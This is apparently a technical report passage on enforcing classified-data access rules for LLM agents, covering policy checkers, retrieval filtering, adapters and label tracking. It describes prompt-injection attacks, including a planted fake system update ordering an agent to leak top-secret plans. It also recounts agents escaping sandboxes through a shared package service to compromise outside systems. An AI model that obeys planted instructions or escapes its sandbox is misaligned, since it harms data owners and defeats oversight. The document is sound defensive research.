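| Call | Rules in code | Model's advice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg's agent requests D3 | Refuse | Not needed | Refuse |
| Adams's agent requests D3 to compare the roads | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Adams's agent requests its fortieth report on the villages | Allow | Refer | A person decides |
| Adams's agent requests D3 because of a planted instruction, and the judge misses it | Allow | Allow | Allow |

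As the last row shows, a deceived judge can at worst leave the agent with the access that the rules alone would give it.

Several recent designs restrict models or rules in this way. In *Language Model Security Modules* (2026), every rule can refuse or stop a request but none can grant permission, so adding a rule can only make the policy stricter. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a faulty rule written by a model may lead the system to ask the user an unnecessary question, but it cannot silently authorise an unsafe action. *Trident* (2026) lets a model choose permission templates for a task and narrow them, for example by lowering a spending limit. Any later addition needs the user's confirmation and must stay within a fixed outer policy. For the resupply mission, a model could similarly limit a search to reports from the past week.

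A model that can only make outcomes stricter can still do harm. An attacker could plant text that makes the judge object to legitimate searches, which might delay the convoy even if no secret leaks. People who see constant requests for approval also tend to accept nearly all of them, so referrals should be rare and go to someone who knows the mission, such as the officer who approved its record. That officer can decide whether Adams needs another village report, but cannot use a referral to give Berg D3, because the code has already refused it and only nation A can authorise D3's release.

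## Checking each call before it runs

For code to decide on access, the software around the agent has to pause every call, collect the facts the rules refer to, and enforce the decision before the tool runs. A gap in any of these steps can expose the source report (D3) even if the rules are correct.

### One call from request to result

Adams's agent is comparing the two roads and writes a call to `search_reports` for record D3. The software handles it as follows:

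1. The enforcement point holds the call. The agent's loop pauses, and the database has received nothing yet.
2. The enforcement point parses the model's text into a tool name and arguments, here `search_reports` and "D3". It rejects a call that does not fit the tool's definition, for example because a required field is missing.
3. The policy checker gathers facts from sources that the agent cannot edit. Adams's attributes come from the credential, the purpose, area and expiry from the mission record, D3's restrictions from its signed label, and the context label from the session's history.
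4. The checker evaluates the rules. All five conditions of the access rule hold.
5. The checker saves the decision in a log, with the facts behind it.
6. The enforcement point releases the call, and D3 enters the agent's context.

A checker has to log each decision before releasing it, because otherwise a full disk could let calls run unrecorded. The checker in *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) returns a decision only after saving the log entry, and returns an error if saving fails. It also evaluates the policy with two separate programs, which must agree on every rule.

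A call can also go wrong after it is released. *LEANGUARD* records a call as sent before the tool runs, so an agent cannot repeat a one-time action while its outcome is unknown. If `send_brief` timed out, the agent could not send Berg a second copy.

### Allow, deny, narrow or refer

The checker needs more than yes and no, because some calls are acceptable only in part or only with somebody's approval. Four calls from the resupply mission show the possible outcomes:

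| Call | What the checker finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Adams's agent requests D3 | All five conditions hold | Allow |
| Berg's agent requests D3 by its number | Berg has no ORCHID approval, and nation B is not on the label | Deny |
| Berg's agent searches for "northern bridge" | The search would match D1 and D2, which Berg may read, and D3, which Berg may not | Narrow the search to records Berg may read |
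| Adams's agent, having read only D1, asks `plan_route` for a detour outside the mission's area | Everything is in order except the area | Refer to the officer who approved the mission record |

Narrowing suits searches because a narrower search returns only part of what the agent requested. Editing other calls is riskier, since a message to a different recipient is a different action. *LEANGUARD* tests automatic corrections on 252 past denials caused by an argument's value. For 88 of them, the software found a similar call and proved that the policy allowed it, usually within 2 milliseconds. Most of these corrections redirected a refund to the customer's original payment method. The test used only past denials, so no agent has yet worked with such corrections.

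A narrowed search can also mislead. Berg's agent would receive D1 and D2 with no sign that anything was missing, and might recommend the northern bridge. A notice that the checker had withheld a record would prevent this, but Berg would then know that the record exists.

A referral suspends the agent until someone with higher authority answers, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes. The approval should cover one exact call, as in *LEANGUARD*, where a confirmation works once and applies only to the action and arguments that the person saw. Approval for one detour would therefore not cover another. After approval, the checker should evaluate the rules again, because the mission may have expired while the officer was deciding.

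*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) gives a reviewing model criteria for referring a call to a person or refusing it. The model refers an otherwise reasonable call if it lacks an essential detail, rests on second-hand authority or would do something important that nobody can undo. It refuses any call that would steal credentials or tamper with the log, whatever authority the agent cites. Designers could write some of these criteria as code instead. For example, code could easily check whether a call falls within the mission's area if the call contains coordinates.

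### Conflicting rules and missing facts

Suppose one rule lets mission members read threat reports, and another bars everyone from D2 while its originator corrects an error. Both apply to Adams's request for D2. Under deny-overrides, the checker refuses the request, whatever order administrators wrote the rules in. Under default deny, the checker also refuses any call that no rule allows.

*LEANGUARD* combines the two principles in one formula:

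allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition holds) ∧ (no check ended in an error)

For the coalition, the mission record's list of tools could supply the permits, and the five conditions would be requirements. The last term covers missing or malformed data. Without it, a rule such as "refuse if the record has a compartment that the user lacks" would not block D3 if the record's compartment field were missing.

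Refusing whenever any fact is missing is safe but stricter than necessary. *PTaCL* (2011), a language for access policies, computes every decision the missing fact could have produced and chooses cautiously among them. Suppose nation B's identity service is down and the checker cannot confirm Berg's compartments. D1 has no compartment, so Berg may read it either way, and the checker can allow the call. If a record required ORCHID and was releasable to B, the decision would depend on the missing fact and the checker would refuse, so users cannot gain access by withholding an attribute.

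### Closing the ways around the checker

Complete mediation means that no request for a protected resource can bypass the check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) analyses an incident at OpenAI in which complete mediation failed. During internal training and evaluation with some safeguards off, OpenAI ran agents in separate sandboxes and restricted their direct network connections. The sandboxes shared a service for downloading software packages, which could send requests to the internet. The agents used this service to escape their sandboxes, then compromised a research cluster at OpenAI and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

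`plan_route` could open a similar gap. If it looked up the weather at each bridge from an outside service, it would disclose the route through a connection that bypassed the enforcement point, even though the checker had approved the agent's call.

The position of the enforcement point also determines which facts reach the checker. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) tests one policy at four positions and finds that some requests cannot carry every fact. A plain web request, for instance, does not include the chain of delegation, so a checker that received only web traffic could not work out which rights Adams, the planning agent and the terrain sub-agent all hold. It is therefore better to check calls where the agent software passes them to tools, and to keep network controls as a second barrier.

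### FORGE and its event graph

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) presents FORGE, a checker whose rules can refer to everything that led up to a call. FORGE wraps the functions that several agent frameworks use to run tools, along with two common libraries for web requests. It records each message, tool call and tool result as a point in an event graph and draws an arrow from each event to any later event it may have influenced. A model's output gets an arrow from everything in the model's context, because FORGE makes no assumption about which parts the model used. This may add unnecessary arrows, but they only make the checks stricter, whereas a missing arrow could hide a leak.

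When an agent requests a tool call, FORGE finds the message that produced it and waits until its rule engine has a complete record of the events that led to that message. It adds facts about the call and the user's verified identity, then evaluates the policy. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took less than a millisecond.

The policy is in Datalog, a database language in which a rule has the form "this holds if all of these hold". Rules can refer to themselves, which makes it easy to trace influence through any number of steps:

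- Tainted(e) if e is untrusted input.
- Tainted(e) if e depends on some event d and Tainted(d).

If the road survey were marked as untrusted, these two rules would taint a brief based on a summary of the survey. A rule can also depend on the order of events. In one case study, FORGE stops a coding agent from publishing code until a security scan has covered every recent edit, and a scan from before an edit does not count. A headquarters could likewise rule that an officer's approval of a brief does not count if the brief is edited afterwards.

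FORGE applies deny-overrides, so a single "deny" blocks a call even if other rules allow it. If the rules produce neither "allow" nor "deny", FORGE uses a default that the administrators choose. For classified data, that default should be to refuse the call.

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that a call the policy denies never runs, provided two conditions hold. *LEANGUARD* relies on the same conditions. The first is complete mediation, which fails if an agent's code opens a raw network connection, because FORGE does not intercept those. The second is faithful observation, which means that the facts given to the policy correctly describe the events, their connections and the identities involved.

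Datalog treats any fact absent from its database as false, so a missing fact can prevent a denial. In Palumbo and colleagues' policy, a rule that checked every destination of a message would have passed a message that listed none, so they added another rule to refuse such messages.

The guarantee also does not ensure that the policy is correct. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate an airline's written rules into Datalog ten times, and only three translations did as well as the handwritten policy on new tasks. A typical error was to require an approved reason for every cancellation, although the airline required one only for claims on travel insurance. The recorded examples used to check the translation included no cancellation that should have been allowed, so an overly strict rule looked correct. Testers therefore need examples of calls the checker should allow as well as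 calls it should refuse.

### The classified-file test

One of FORGE's test policies implements the two Bell-LaPadula rules:

- No read up: the agent may read a file *f* only if its clearance is at least as high as the file's level.
 clearance(agent) ≥ level(*f*)
- No write down: the agent may email a recipient *r* only if the recipient's clearance is at least as high as the agent's.
 clearance(*r*) ≥ clearance(agent)

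These rules compare levels only. If the coalition copied them unchanged, Adams's agent could send ORCHID material to Berg, since both officers hold SECRET. The coalition would have to replace "≥" with dominance, which also compares compartments.

A second policy, called toxic flow, lets the agent read any file. It blocks email to outside recipients once both untrusted text and sensitive data have influenced the agent.

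Palumbo and colleagues tested both policies on an agent running GPT-4.1-mini, with files from unclassified to top secret and an email tool. In the attack, the user asked for a summary of a document about another company. The document contained a fake system update that ordered the agent to send top-secret merger plans to an outside "compliance auditor". In the benign task, the agent summarised a secret quarterly report for a colleague with sufficient clearance. Each configuration had five trials:

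| Configuration | Top-secret data sent out | Benign tasks completed | Mean run time | Calls blocked during the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt only | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5.3 s | None |
| Bell-LaPadula, agent at SECRET | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 7.6 s | 9 file listings, 2 emails |
| Bell-LaPadula, agent at TOP SECRET | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 7.9 s | 9 emails |
| Toxic flow | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 11.1 s | 6 emails |

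The two Bell-LaPadula configurations stopped the attack at different points. At SECRET, the merger plans never appeared in the agent's list of files, so their contents never entered its context. At TOP SECRET, the agent read the plans, and only the check on email stopped them from leaving. The SECRET setting is safer because material that never enters the context cannot leak through another, unblocked route.

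Some of the extra time came from the agent retrying after denials. Five trials are too few to rule out occasional failures. GPT-4.1-mini is an old, small model, and a current one might well resist this trick, but the enforced policies would block the email either way.

### The cost in unfinished tasks

The benign task in that test was easy, so AgentDojo, a public benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, gives a better idea of how much legitimate work enforcement blocks. Its attackers plant instructions in tool results. Palumbo and colleagues ran a GPT-4o agent through 97 benign tasks and 949 attacks, five times per configuration. In all the results below, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which by itself reduced successful attacks from 25.2% to 14.1%.

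| Added defence | Benign tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks | Mean run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 5.9 s |
| Model chooses the permitted tools in advance | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 6.4 s |
| FORGE, information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 10.2 s |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 7.7 s |

The information-flow policy, taken from an earlier system called FIDES, blocks every consequential call once untrusted text is in the agent's context. Under this policy, the agent completed 60% fewer benign tasks. The provenance policy instead examines the call's arguments. It checks, for example, whether a recipient's address came from the user or a trusted record and whether the user asked for that kind of action. It was about as secure as the information-flow policy, and the agent completed only a quarter fewer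 benign tasks.

AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even when FORGE blocked the harmful calls. Excluding those attacks, the success rates fall to 0.3% for the information-flow policy and 0.2% for provenance. In the remaining attacks, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its answer, which required no tool call. A poisoned road survey could likewise lead an agent to name the wrong bridge in its answer, and a checker that examines only tool calls would not prevent it.

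A stricter default reduces task completion more. In another benchmark, *LEANGUARD* gave agents permission to read but not to write. The success rate of direct prompt injections fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the completion rate for benign tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Completion did not change in the telecoms tasks, which rarely required writing.

Enforcement can also improve results. On simulated customer-service tasks, FORGE raised the average completion rate from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop. The policy in these tasks was the company's own rules, so a denial often corrected a mistake that would have spoiled the task. For Adams, a denial because of an expired mission might help in the same way, but a denial based on ORCHID usually leaves the agent with less information.

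### What to tell the model after a denial

When FORGE denies a call, it returns the reason and a suggestion. In the classified-file test, the reason in the toxic-flow message was that the email would expose sensitive data under the influence of untrusted input, and the suggestion was not to write to external addresses.

FORGE was tested on a drug-safety research system whose agents had to obtain approval before querying a US Food and Drug Administration database. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. With FORGE, they read the denial message, obtained approval and still answered all 15 questions correctly. The denial message included an instruction to keep requesting approval until it was granted, which would be very unsuitable if the approver were a duty officer.

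*LEANGUARD* makes a direct comparison, using five Qwen models on customer-service tasks. When a denial named the broken rule and gave a hint, the number of blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. The agents then met the requirement and completed the action in 48 cases, up from 34. Task completion rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance.

Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, argue for withholding the reason, because a manipulated model could use it to probe the limits of the policy. In their system, a model plans a set of tool calls and separate software runs them. Before each call, a gate applies three tests:

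- The tool is on the permitted list: *t* ∈ *S*.
- The call's impact is within the limits for the task and the tool: *I*(*t*, *p*) ≤ min(σ, *c*). Reading counts as 0, writing as 1 and deleting as 2.
- An outside authority allows the call: *C*(*t*, *p*, *u*) = allow.

Here *t* is the tool, *p* its arguments and *u* the user. The task's limit, σ, comes from whoever started the task and never from the model. The third test, which Guerin and Guerin call "clearance", is approval for a single call and is unrelated to a person's security clearance. The gate sends the tool, arguments and user to an external service, which approves or refuses the call. Nation A could run such a service for ORCHID and decide each request itself without giving the coalition its list of approved officers. Every call the service covers would then depend on a connection to nation A.

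If the gate refuses a call, the model receives only a message that the step failed, as if the tool had crashed. The message reveals nothing about compartments, but it also gives an agent no information it could use to correct an honest mistake. KAIJU responds to failures by having a model try different arguments or another tool, which makes sense after a crash but wastes effort after a denial. Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) found in *From Denial to Detour* that agents tend to treat an unexplained failure as a technical fault, and that they stop more often when told that a call was denied, unless the message also hints at another way to finish the task.

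Guerin and Guerin's claim that their design leaves nothing to probe is too strong, because the model still learns which steps fail and could infer some of the policy by varying them. Their experiments measured speed and task completion but did not test attacks on the gate.

In the *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), the server returns a fixed reason code and saves the action as a draft if the agent may not carry it out by itself. The coalition could give the model a short code such as "denied" or "needs approval" and keep the full reason in the log. A hint is useful if it names a step that satisfies the rule, such as asking the mission officer to extend the area, but it should not suggest another tool. When Berg requests D3, even "denied" confirms that the record exists, so the checker could return the same code for record numbers that nobody has assigned.

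### When the checker is out of reach

A field headquarters can lose its link to the checker for hours. *Faramesh* (2026) specifies that a crash or timeout leads to denial and that a lost connection leads to denial or delay, but never to permission. KAIJU likewise refuses a call if the outside authority does not answer in time.

Adams would then have to plan the convoy without the agent whenever the link failed, and staff might turn to unofficial tools. On the podcast Zero Trusts Given, a guest from US Special Operations Command argued that disconnected units need to make such decisions locally and that their commanders need authority to adapt the policy.

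Reusing stored decisions lets an agent continue with little delay, but those decisions go out of date. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) measured this on a data-sharing platform. Checking every action afresh took up to 52 milliseconds in 95% of cases and let through no actions on revoked authority. Storing decisions for five seconds removed almost all of the delay but let through 99 actions on revoked authority, and storing them for thirty seconds let through 591. During an outage, stored permissions stay in force until they expire. *RTS-ABAC* (2026), a design for electrical substations, therefore allows a maximum lifetime for each stored decision.

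Adding more checkers helps if one of them breaks down. *Beyond Centralized Policy Decision Points* (2026) has several nodes decide by strict majority and refuse a call if there is too little valid evidence. A headquarters cut off from most of the nodes would still have every call refused.

A more useful option would be to run a complete checker at the headquarters, with signed copies of the rules, the mission record and the officers' attributes. It could make proper decisions on new calls, although the copied facts would slowly go out of date. Adams's ten-minute credential would also expire, so the identity service would have to issue a longer-lasting one in advance for offline use. If Adams lost ORCHID approval during the outage, the local checker's records would still show the approval until the link returned.

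The time limits should therefore depend on the harm an outdated decision could do. The local checker might allow the road survey for the rest of the mission, refuse D3 after an hour without contact, and hold any brief to another nation until the link is back. Nation A could authorise its local commander to extend the hour for D3. It could not give that commander the same power over nation B's reports, because only nation B can decide how long its partners may rely on an old approval.

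## Limiting what the model can draw on

When Berg's agent searches for "northern bridge", the policy checker narrows the search to records Berg may read. The search software then has to apply that limit to an index that may hold millions of passages with different labels. How it does this affects how much the agent finds as well as what leaks. A model can also answer from what it learned in training without making a tool call, in which case the enforcement point has no call to intercept.

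### Four places to apply the limit

Search systems for language models usually compare meanings instead of words. Software turns each chunk of text into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts on similar subjects have similar vectors. It does the same with the query and returns the chunks whose vectors are nearest. Comparing the query with every vector is slow in a large archive, so most indexes link each vector to some of its neighbours, and a search follows these links towards the query's vector. This is faster but can miss some of the best matches. A search's recall is the share it returns of the best matches the user is allowed to see.

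| Method | Speed | Completeness | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter before the search | Fast if the user may read little, slow if the readable set is large | Full, if the software compares the query with every readable chunk | The index holds an old copy of a label |
| Filter after the search | Fast if the user may read nearly everything, slow otherwise | Poor, unless the search fetches many extra hits | Few results, or none |
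| Separate index per compartment or group of readers | Usually the fastest | High | A chunk stays in an index after its label changes |
| Rewrite the database query | Usually little extra time | Full, for data in tables | The limit covers only part of the query |

### What filtering afterwards costs

Suppose Berg may read 20% of an index, and access is independent of relevance. On average, two of the top ten hits remain after those Berg may not read are removed. The chance that none remains is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, in which case the agent would receive nothing and might tell Berg that there are no reports on the bridge.

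The usual remedy is to fetch more hits. In *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026) multiply the number of hits fetched by the ratio of the whole index to the part the user may read. For Berg that ratio is five, so fetching 50 hits would leave ten readable ones on average. Under the same assumption, 44% of searches would still leave fewer than ten. Fetching 80 would bring that share below 5%. A user who may read only 1% of the index would need to fetch 1,000 hits to get an average of ten readable ones.

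Access is seldom independent of relevance, however. Reports that a bridge is about to become unsafe are more likely to be in ORCHID than reports about potholes, so the best matches for Berg's query may be the ones Berg may not read. Han and colleagues tested this case on a million image vectors with 82 roles, using queries that resembled data outside the role's permissions:

| Method | Data stored, relative to one copy | Recall of the top ten |
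|---|---|---|
| One index, filtered afterwards | 1× | 0.90–0.93 |
| One index, filtered during the search (ACORN-1) | about 1× | below 0.40 |
| The same with more links (ACORN-γ) | about 1× | 0.94–0.97 |
| Separate index for each role | 11.4× | at least 0.99 |
| VEDA, which copies and merges groups of data | 1.1× | at least 0.99 |

A recall of 0.90 means one in ten of the best readable passages is missing, even with the search already widened. The single filtered index was also the slowest of these methods, and the separate indexes were the fastest.

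The benefit of splitting the index depends on how much of the data each user may read. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) compares splitting the index with filtering results after the search, using a million Wikipedia passages and 1,000 simulated users and holding recall at 0.95. In a hierarchical organisation whose users could read 3.6% of the data on average, a partial split made searches six times faster for 1.4 times the storage. When users could read 28.5%, even a full split by role brought hardly any gain. In a coalition archive with many compartments and nations, Berg's access is probably closer to the first case and Adams's to the second.

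### Filtering first

If the software selects the readable chunks by their labels and compares the query with each one, it won't miss any of the closest matches among them. This works well for small sets. Han and colleagues found that, on a laptop, comparing every vector was faster than following links for groups of up to about 3,000.

For larger sets, designers try to filter while the search follows the links. But if most of a chunk's neighbours are unreadable and the search skips them, it can run out of links before it reaches the best readable match. ACORN gives each vector a longer list of neighbours to prevent this. Its lighter version, ACORN-1, still missed most of the best matches in the test above.

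### Separate indexes

A separate index for each role avoids the problem because the role can read every chunk in its index. However, a chunk open to ten roles must be stored in ten indexes. Across three datasets, Han and colleagues found that this approach used 5.3 to 15.1 times the original storage. An index for every combination of roles takes even more. Zhong and colleagues measured between 74 and 408 times the storage of a single index in the three settings where users could hold several roles.

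Grouping chunks by label instead of by reader avoids the copies. The coalition could keep one index for text labelled like the road survey (D1), another for text like the threat report (D2) and a third for ORCHID. Adams's agent would search all three and Berg's the first two, and the software would merge the results. But the coalition could need many indexes, because three levels, two compartments and three nations allow 3 × 4 × 7 = 84 different labels, before anyone adds purposes. Most of these indexes would be empty, but a search might still have to visit dozens of small ones.

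VEDA, designed by Han and colleagues, copies some groups and merges others, within a storage limit, so that each search visits fewer indexes. Searches visited fewer than seven on average. When a user is allowed to read more than 80% of the data, the system uses a single filtered index instead, because that is more efficient for broad access.

A merged index contains text that some of its users may not read, so its safety again depends on a filter. That risk is reasonable for two groups of CONFIDENTIAL road reports, but not for ORCHID. A separate ORCHID index can run on its own machine with its own credential, so a fault in the filtering software would expose no ORCHID text to Berg.

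American contractors sell a version of this to intelligence agencies. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, describes an analyst working on Iraq whose assistant can search only a library of documents for that task. The assistant could not answer a question about Chinese military technology because its library has no documents on the subject. Separate libraries therefore enforce need-to-know as well as compartments, as long as someone keeps each library matched to its task.

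### Permissions that change after indexing

Separate indexes go out of date just as chunk labels do. If nation A removes nation B from D2's releasability list, an index for B's officers still holds D2 until somebody updates it. When a document is removed from a role, HoneyBee deletes it from only the affected partitions. When a user is removed, it changes only the table that directs searches to partitions. Han and colleagues leave revoking permissions to future work, noting that deleting vectors from one large linked index can break the paths that searches follow and force a complete rebuild.

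The checker should therefore compare every hit with its source's current label before releasing it, whichever index it came from. This check removes hits the user is no longer allowed to see, but it cannot add documents the user has gained access to since the index was last updated. If nation A releases a new survey to B in the morning and the index updates overnight, Berg's agent will plan the convoy without the survey.

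### Rewriting database queries

Much of what a staff needs is in tables, where an exact condition can replace the approximate search. The enforcement point, or the database itself, adds the user's limits to the query before running it. Suppose the coalition keeps a table of sightings in which the source column is ORCHID, and Berg's agent writes:

```
SELECT time, source FROM sightings
WHERE place = 'northern bridge'
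```

In simplified form, the database would run:

```
SELECT time FROM sightings
WHERE place = 'northern bridge'
  AND level is SECRET or lower
  AND compartments is empty
  AND releasability includes B
  AND purposes includes 'resupply planning'
```

The added conditions limit the rows, and removing `source` limits the columns. PostgreSQL and SQL Server can add row conditions automatically, a feature called row-level security. In the version that Zhong and colleagues describe, the database looks up the user's roles and their permissions in ordinary tables for every query, so a change to either takes effect at the next one.

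The typical mistake is to restrict only the columns that a query displays. If Berg's agent asked for the times of all sightings where the source column contains a particular name, the answer would show only times, but any result would confirm that this person had reported something. The rewriting program must reject a forbidden column wherever it appears in the query, including in conditions and sorting. The database must apply the row limits before it calculates totals. Administrators must also check which account the agent uses, because PostgreSQL exempts a table's owner from row-level security by default.

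### Why the model must not receive the removed hits

Sun and colleagues built their method because a model can reproduce whatever is in its context, regardless of the access rules. They consider rules in the prompt a weak safeguard, because models have a poor grasp of complex permissions and are vulnerable to prompt injection. Giving the model all ten hits, marking two as readable and telling it to ignore the rest would simplify the search and provide more material for judging relevance, but the model could still reveal the other eight.

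In an agent, the removed hits would also stay in the context for every later step, so the coalition would have to treat everything the agent wrote afterwards as ORCHID material.

The software should therefore discard unreadable hits before it passes on anything about them, including titles, extracts and relevance scores. The order of processing matters too. Some systems use a second language model to rank or summarise the hits, and if that step comes before the filter, a summary can carry D3's warning into Berg's session under D1's label. (Berg may still learn something from a gap in the results, which is a separate leak.)

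### Why nobody can filter trained-in knowledge by document

Fine-tuning on a document slightly changes many of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and fine-tuning on the next document changes many of the same ones. Afterwards no part of the model corresponds to D3, so the system has nothing it can label as D3 or leave out when Berg asks a question. In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) consider it nearly impossible to separate knowledge cleanly by permission, because that knowledge is spread across the network and mixed with general abilities.

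A model fine-tuned on D1, D2 and D3 could therefore warn Berg about the bridge without searching. Such a model needs the same label as a summary of all three records, so Berg could not use it. If nation A later had to withdraw D3, it would have to go back to a version from before the fine-tuning and train it again on D1 and D2.

Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst whose company prepares documents for secure retrieval, told German that if every analyst's assistant knew all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window". The argument is sound, although Raymond has a product to sell. Keeping an organisation's files out of training does have a drawback, because a model trained on them can learn the organisation's language and notice connections that a search would miss.

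The Pentagon wants those benefits, and The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, relaying a March 2026 report by MIT Technology Review, describes a plan to train military versions of commercial models inside accredited data centres. The department would keep ownership of the data and start with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. Training inside a secure building protects the data from outsiders, but it does not separate one cleared user from another. By September, Vincent was reporting early deployments of "military-tuned" models, though such tuning need not involve classified text.

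Steering a trained model away from forbidden knowledge helps only partly. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the internal activations of three small models according to the user's department, which added 10% to 25% to the running time. Prompts in which a user pretended to hold another role succeeded 8% to 10% of the time, compared with 28% to 31% when the rules were only in the prompt. The lower rate is still too high to protect against someone who can keep asking.

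### Separate models for separate domains

Designers can keep knowledge separate during training if it cannot be separated afterwards. Özgür and Uygun, whose early design for NATO use filters documents by role and clearance, also proposed separating trained knowledge by role and clearance. Their model combines networks called experts, each trained on one set of documents, with a router that selects which experts answer. They train one expert for every role at each of NATO's four classification levels and at the unclassified level, so four roles need 4 × 5 = 20 experts. The router gives a weight of zero to any expert the user is not allowed to consult.

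Özgür and Uygun did not test the design. It would work only if training an expert on secret documents did not change any component the experts share, including the router. It also has no experts for compartments or nations, and adding them would multiply the number of experts, which is already twenty.

In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) developed the idea further and measured it. They divide data into security domains, each a set of records that require the same credentials. They leave the base model unchanged and train adapters, small sets of extra parameters that software can switch on or off. The system, not the user, determines which domains the user may access. They formally define an answer as correct if the model produced it using only the base model and parameters trained on those domains.

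A user with access to several domains needs several adapters, and the researchers tried three ways of combining them:

- **Activate** switches on all the user's adapters and averages their effects. It needs no extra training, but answers became very poor beyond two domains.
- **Merge** combines the finished adapters into one for each combination of domains that users hold. It copes better with three or more domains, but quality still falls as the number grows.
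- **Union** trains a new adapter on the pooled data of each combination. It gives the best answers, but *n* domains can have up to 2ⁿ combinations.

To check that the separation works, they define access advantage. An auditor asks a question from one user's domains, first as that user and then as someone with entirely different domains, and compares the scores:

access advantage = average of [score with the right domains − score with the wrong domains]

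They measure it with two indices. The Utility Gap Index is the difference in answer quality. The Domain Distinguishability Index measures how well an auditor can tell from the model's behaviour which domain's data the active adapter was trained on. In the version used here, a score of 0.5 means the auditor does no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect identification.

Jayaraman and colleagues tested two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on five public datasets. With one domain per user, distinguishability was between 0.93 and 1.00 on four of the datasets. The utility gap was much smaller, reaching about 0.5 at best. With two domains per user, the method of combination made a large difference. These are the gaps in exact-answer accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B:

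| Dataset | Activate | Merge | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, questions on hazardous knowledge | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| RCV1, news articles | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

The figures for Activate and Merge are low mainly because authorised users got worse answers, not because outsiders got better ones. On the fifth dataset, PubMedQA, the gap was close to zero even with one domain, because the researchers had split similar medical questions into artificial domains. A user without the right adapter could get answers about as good from the neighbouring one.

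The two indices show that the adapters behave differently, which would expose a fault such as loading the same adapter for everyone, but they do not measure how often a secret reaches the wrong person. ORCHID text is protected because Berg's session never loads parameters trained on it. This protection is much firmer than an instruction or a steering method, as long as nobody put an ORCHID document in another domain's training set.

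The method is suited to cases where there are few domains and they overlap little, as Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge. The four records in the worked example have four different labels, so they make four domains with up to 15 combinations. Ten labels would make up to 1,023. Real users hold only some of these combinations, but each new one requires another round of training under Union, and withdrawing a document requires retraining every adapter trained on it.

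*DOMBA*, by Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, avoids the combinations by training two models on data with different access restrictions and merging their predictions, so that a word becomes likely only if both models give it a high probability. A warning in only one model's training data would seldom appear in the output, even for Adams, who is entitled to see it.

Adapters make the most sense for a large, stable body of text with a single label, such as one nation's doctrine manuals. Mission reports change by the hour and have different labels, so the agent should retrieve them instead. If nation A trains an adapter on ORCHID reports, the checker can treat the adapter as a record with their combined label and load it only for a user who meets all five conditions. Anything Adams's agent then writes needs that label too, even if the agent has not opened any ORCHID reports.

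## Tracking what the model has read

The five conditions of the access rule govern only what enters the agent's context. Once Adams's agent has read the source report (D3), any sentence, search query or tool argument it writes afterwards may depend on that report. The software therefore has to track what the model has read and apply the same restrictions to what the model writes.

### Combining labels

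The software keeps one context label for the session and updates it whenever a result enters the context. Each field follows its own rule:

- level(context) = the highest level of any record read
- compartments(context) = the union of the records' compartments
- releasability(context) = the intersection of the records' lists of nations
- purposes(context) = the intersection of the records' permitted purposes

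The rule applies the lattice model from Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). In a lattice, any two labels have a least upper bound, which is the least strict label that still respects both. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) combines lists of permitted readers by the same intersection. When the software intersects purposes, it should treat each permitted purpose as including everything below it in the tree. Route planning is below logistics, so a record permitted for logistics and a record permitted for route planning can together be used for route planning.

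Before the agent sends anything, the checker repeats conditions 1 to 4 with the recipient in place of the user and the context label in place of the record's label. Adams's request for a brief to Berg then has these outcomes:

| Records read so far | Level and compartments | Releasable to | Permitted purposes | May the agent send Berg the brief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | CONFIDENTIAL | A, B, C | resupply planning, medical support | Yes |
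| D1, D2 | SECRET | A, B | resupply planning | Yes |
| D1, D2, D3 | SECRET, ORCHID | A | resupply planning | No |
| D4, D1, D2 | SECRET | A, B | none | No |

The checker blocks the brief in the third row, even if its text is identical to the brief in the second, because nobody can show that D3 did not influence it. The agent can also no longer call `plan_route`, because that tool runs on a system labelled SECRET with no compartments.

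The last row could arise if Adams is also the deputy medical planner and opened the medical roster (D4) for medical support that morning. D4 may be used only for medical support and the threat report (D2) only for resupply planning, so no purpose is allowed for a context that contains both. Strictly applied, the rule then forbids any further use of the context, including to answer Adams.

The order of reading does not affect the final label, and no later read can loosen it. *APPA* (2026), another design for tracking labels, therefore checks each call against the label the session would have after that call. A system could use the same calculation to warn Adams, before the agent opens D3, that opening it would rule out a brief to Berg.

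### Label creep

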